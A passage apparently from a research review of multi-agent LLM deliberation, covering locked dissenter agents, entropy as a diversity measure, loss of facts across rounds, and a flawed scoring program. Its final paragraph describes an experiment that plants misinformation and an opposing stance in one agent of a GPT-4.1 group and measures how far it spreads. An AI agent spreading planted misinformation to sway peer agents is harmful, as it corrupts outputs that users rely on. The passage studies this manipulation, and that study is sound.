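Locked dissenters can also win over some regular agents, depending on how those agents respond. With the majority-following rule of De Marzo and colleagues, a majority force of 2 and no bias, about 2% of regular agents dissent from an established majority at any time. If 10% of the population is locked on the other side, the share of regular agents who dissent rises to about 6%. In total, 15% of the population then dissents, and nearly two thirds of these dissenters are locked agents. If regular agents copy a random peer instead, dissenters locked on one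 side eventually end the diversity they were supposed to protect, so the designer would have to lock agents on both sides.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured diversity by entropy, which is zero when all agents give the same yes-or-no answer and highest when they split evenly. Prompting agents to be stubborn kept entropy much higher over three rounds than a default or open-minded prompt did. But the whole group got the stubborn prompt, so the result shows that the prompt worked for a few rounds and doesn't show how stubborn agents would affect regular ones. Entropy can also mislead in a mixed group, because a single dissenter who never changes its answer in a group of five would produce 72% of the maximum entropy even if the other four agreed completely.

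The stubborn agents weren't better informed, either. Each agent had received some of the facts about an issue, and many of those facts usually dropped out during discussion. In the main experiments, up to 72% of the important facts no longer appeared in any agent's reply by the third round. Prompting agents to be stubborn changed this only modestly. A group can therefore still disagree after many of the facts behind the disagreement have dropped out.

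A fair test would run the same group with and without locked dissenters and score only the regular agents. None of these studies did this, but YS ran a related test, inserting one dissenting message into groups whose members mostly had private objections. Open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, but in at most 26% with each of the other seven models, and in none with Kimi-K2.7. These figures may be too high because the scoring program counted the word "concerns" as opposition. The inserted message used that word, so an agent that replied "I understand your concerns" could have been counted as a dissenter. A single message is also a weaker intervention than an agent that keeps objecting.

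Wan and colleagues did separate the two kinds of influence in another experiment. They gave one agent in a GPT-4.1 group a piece of misinformation and a stance opposed to the other agents'. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, but only 37.4% of the normal agents included it in their own conclusions.
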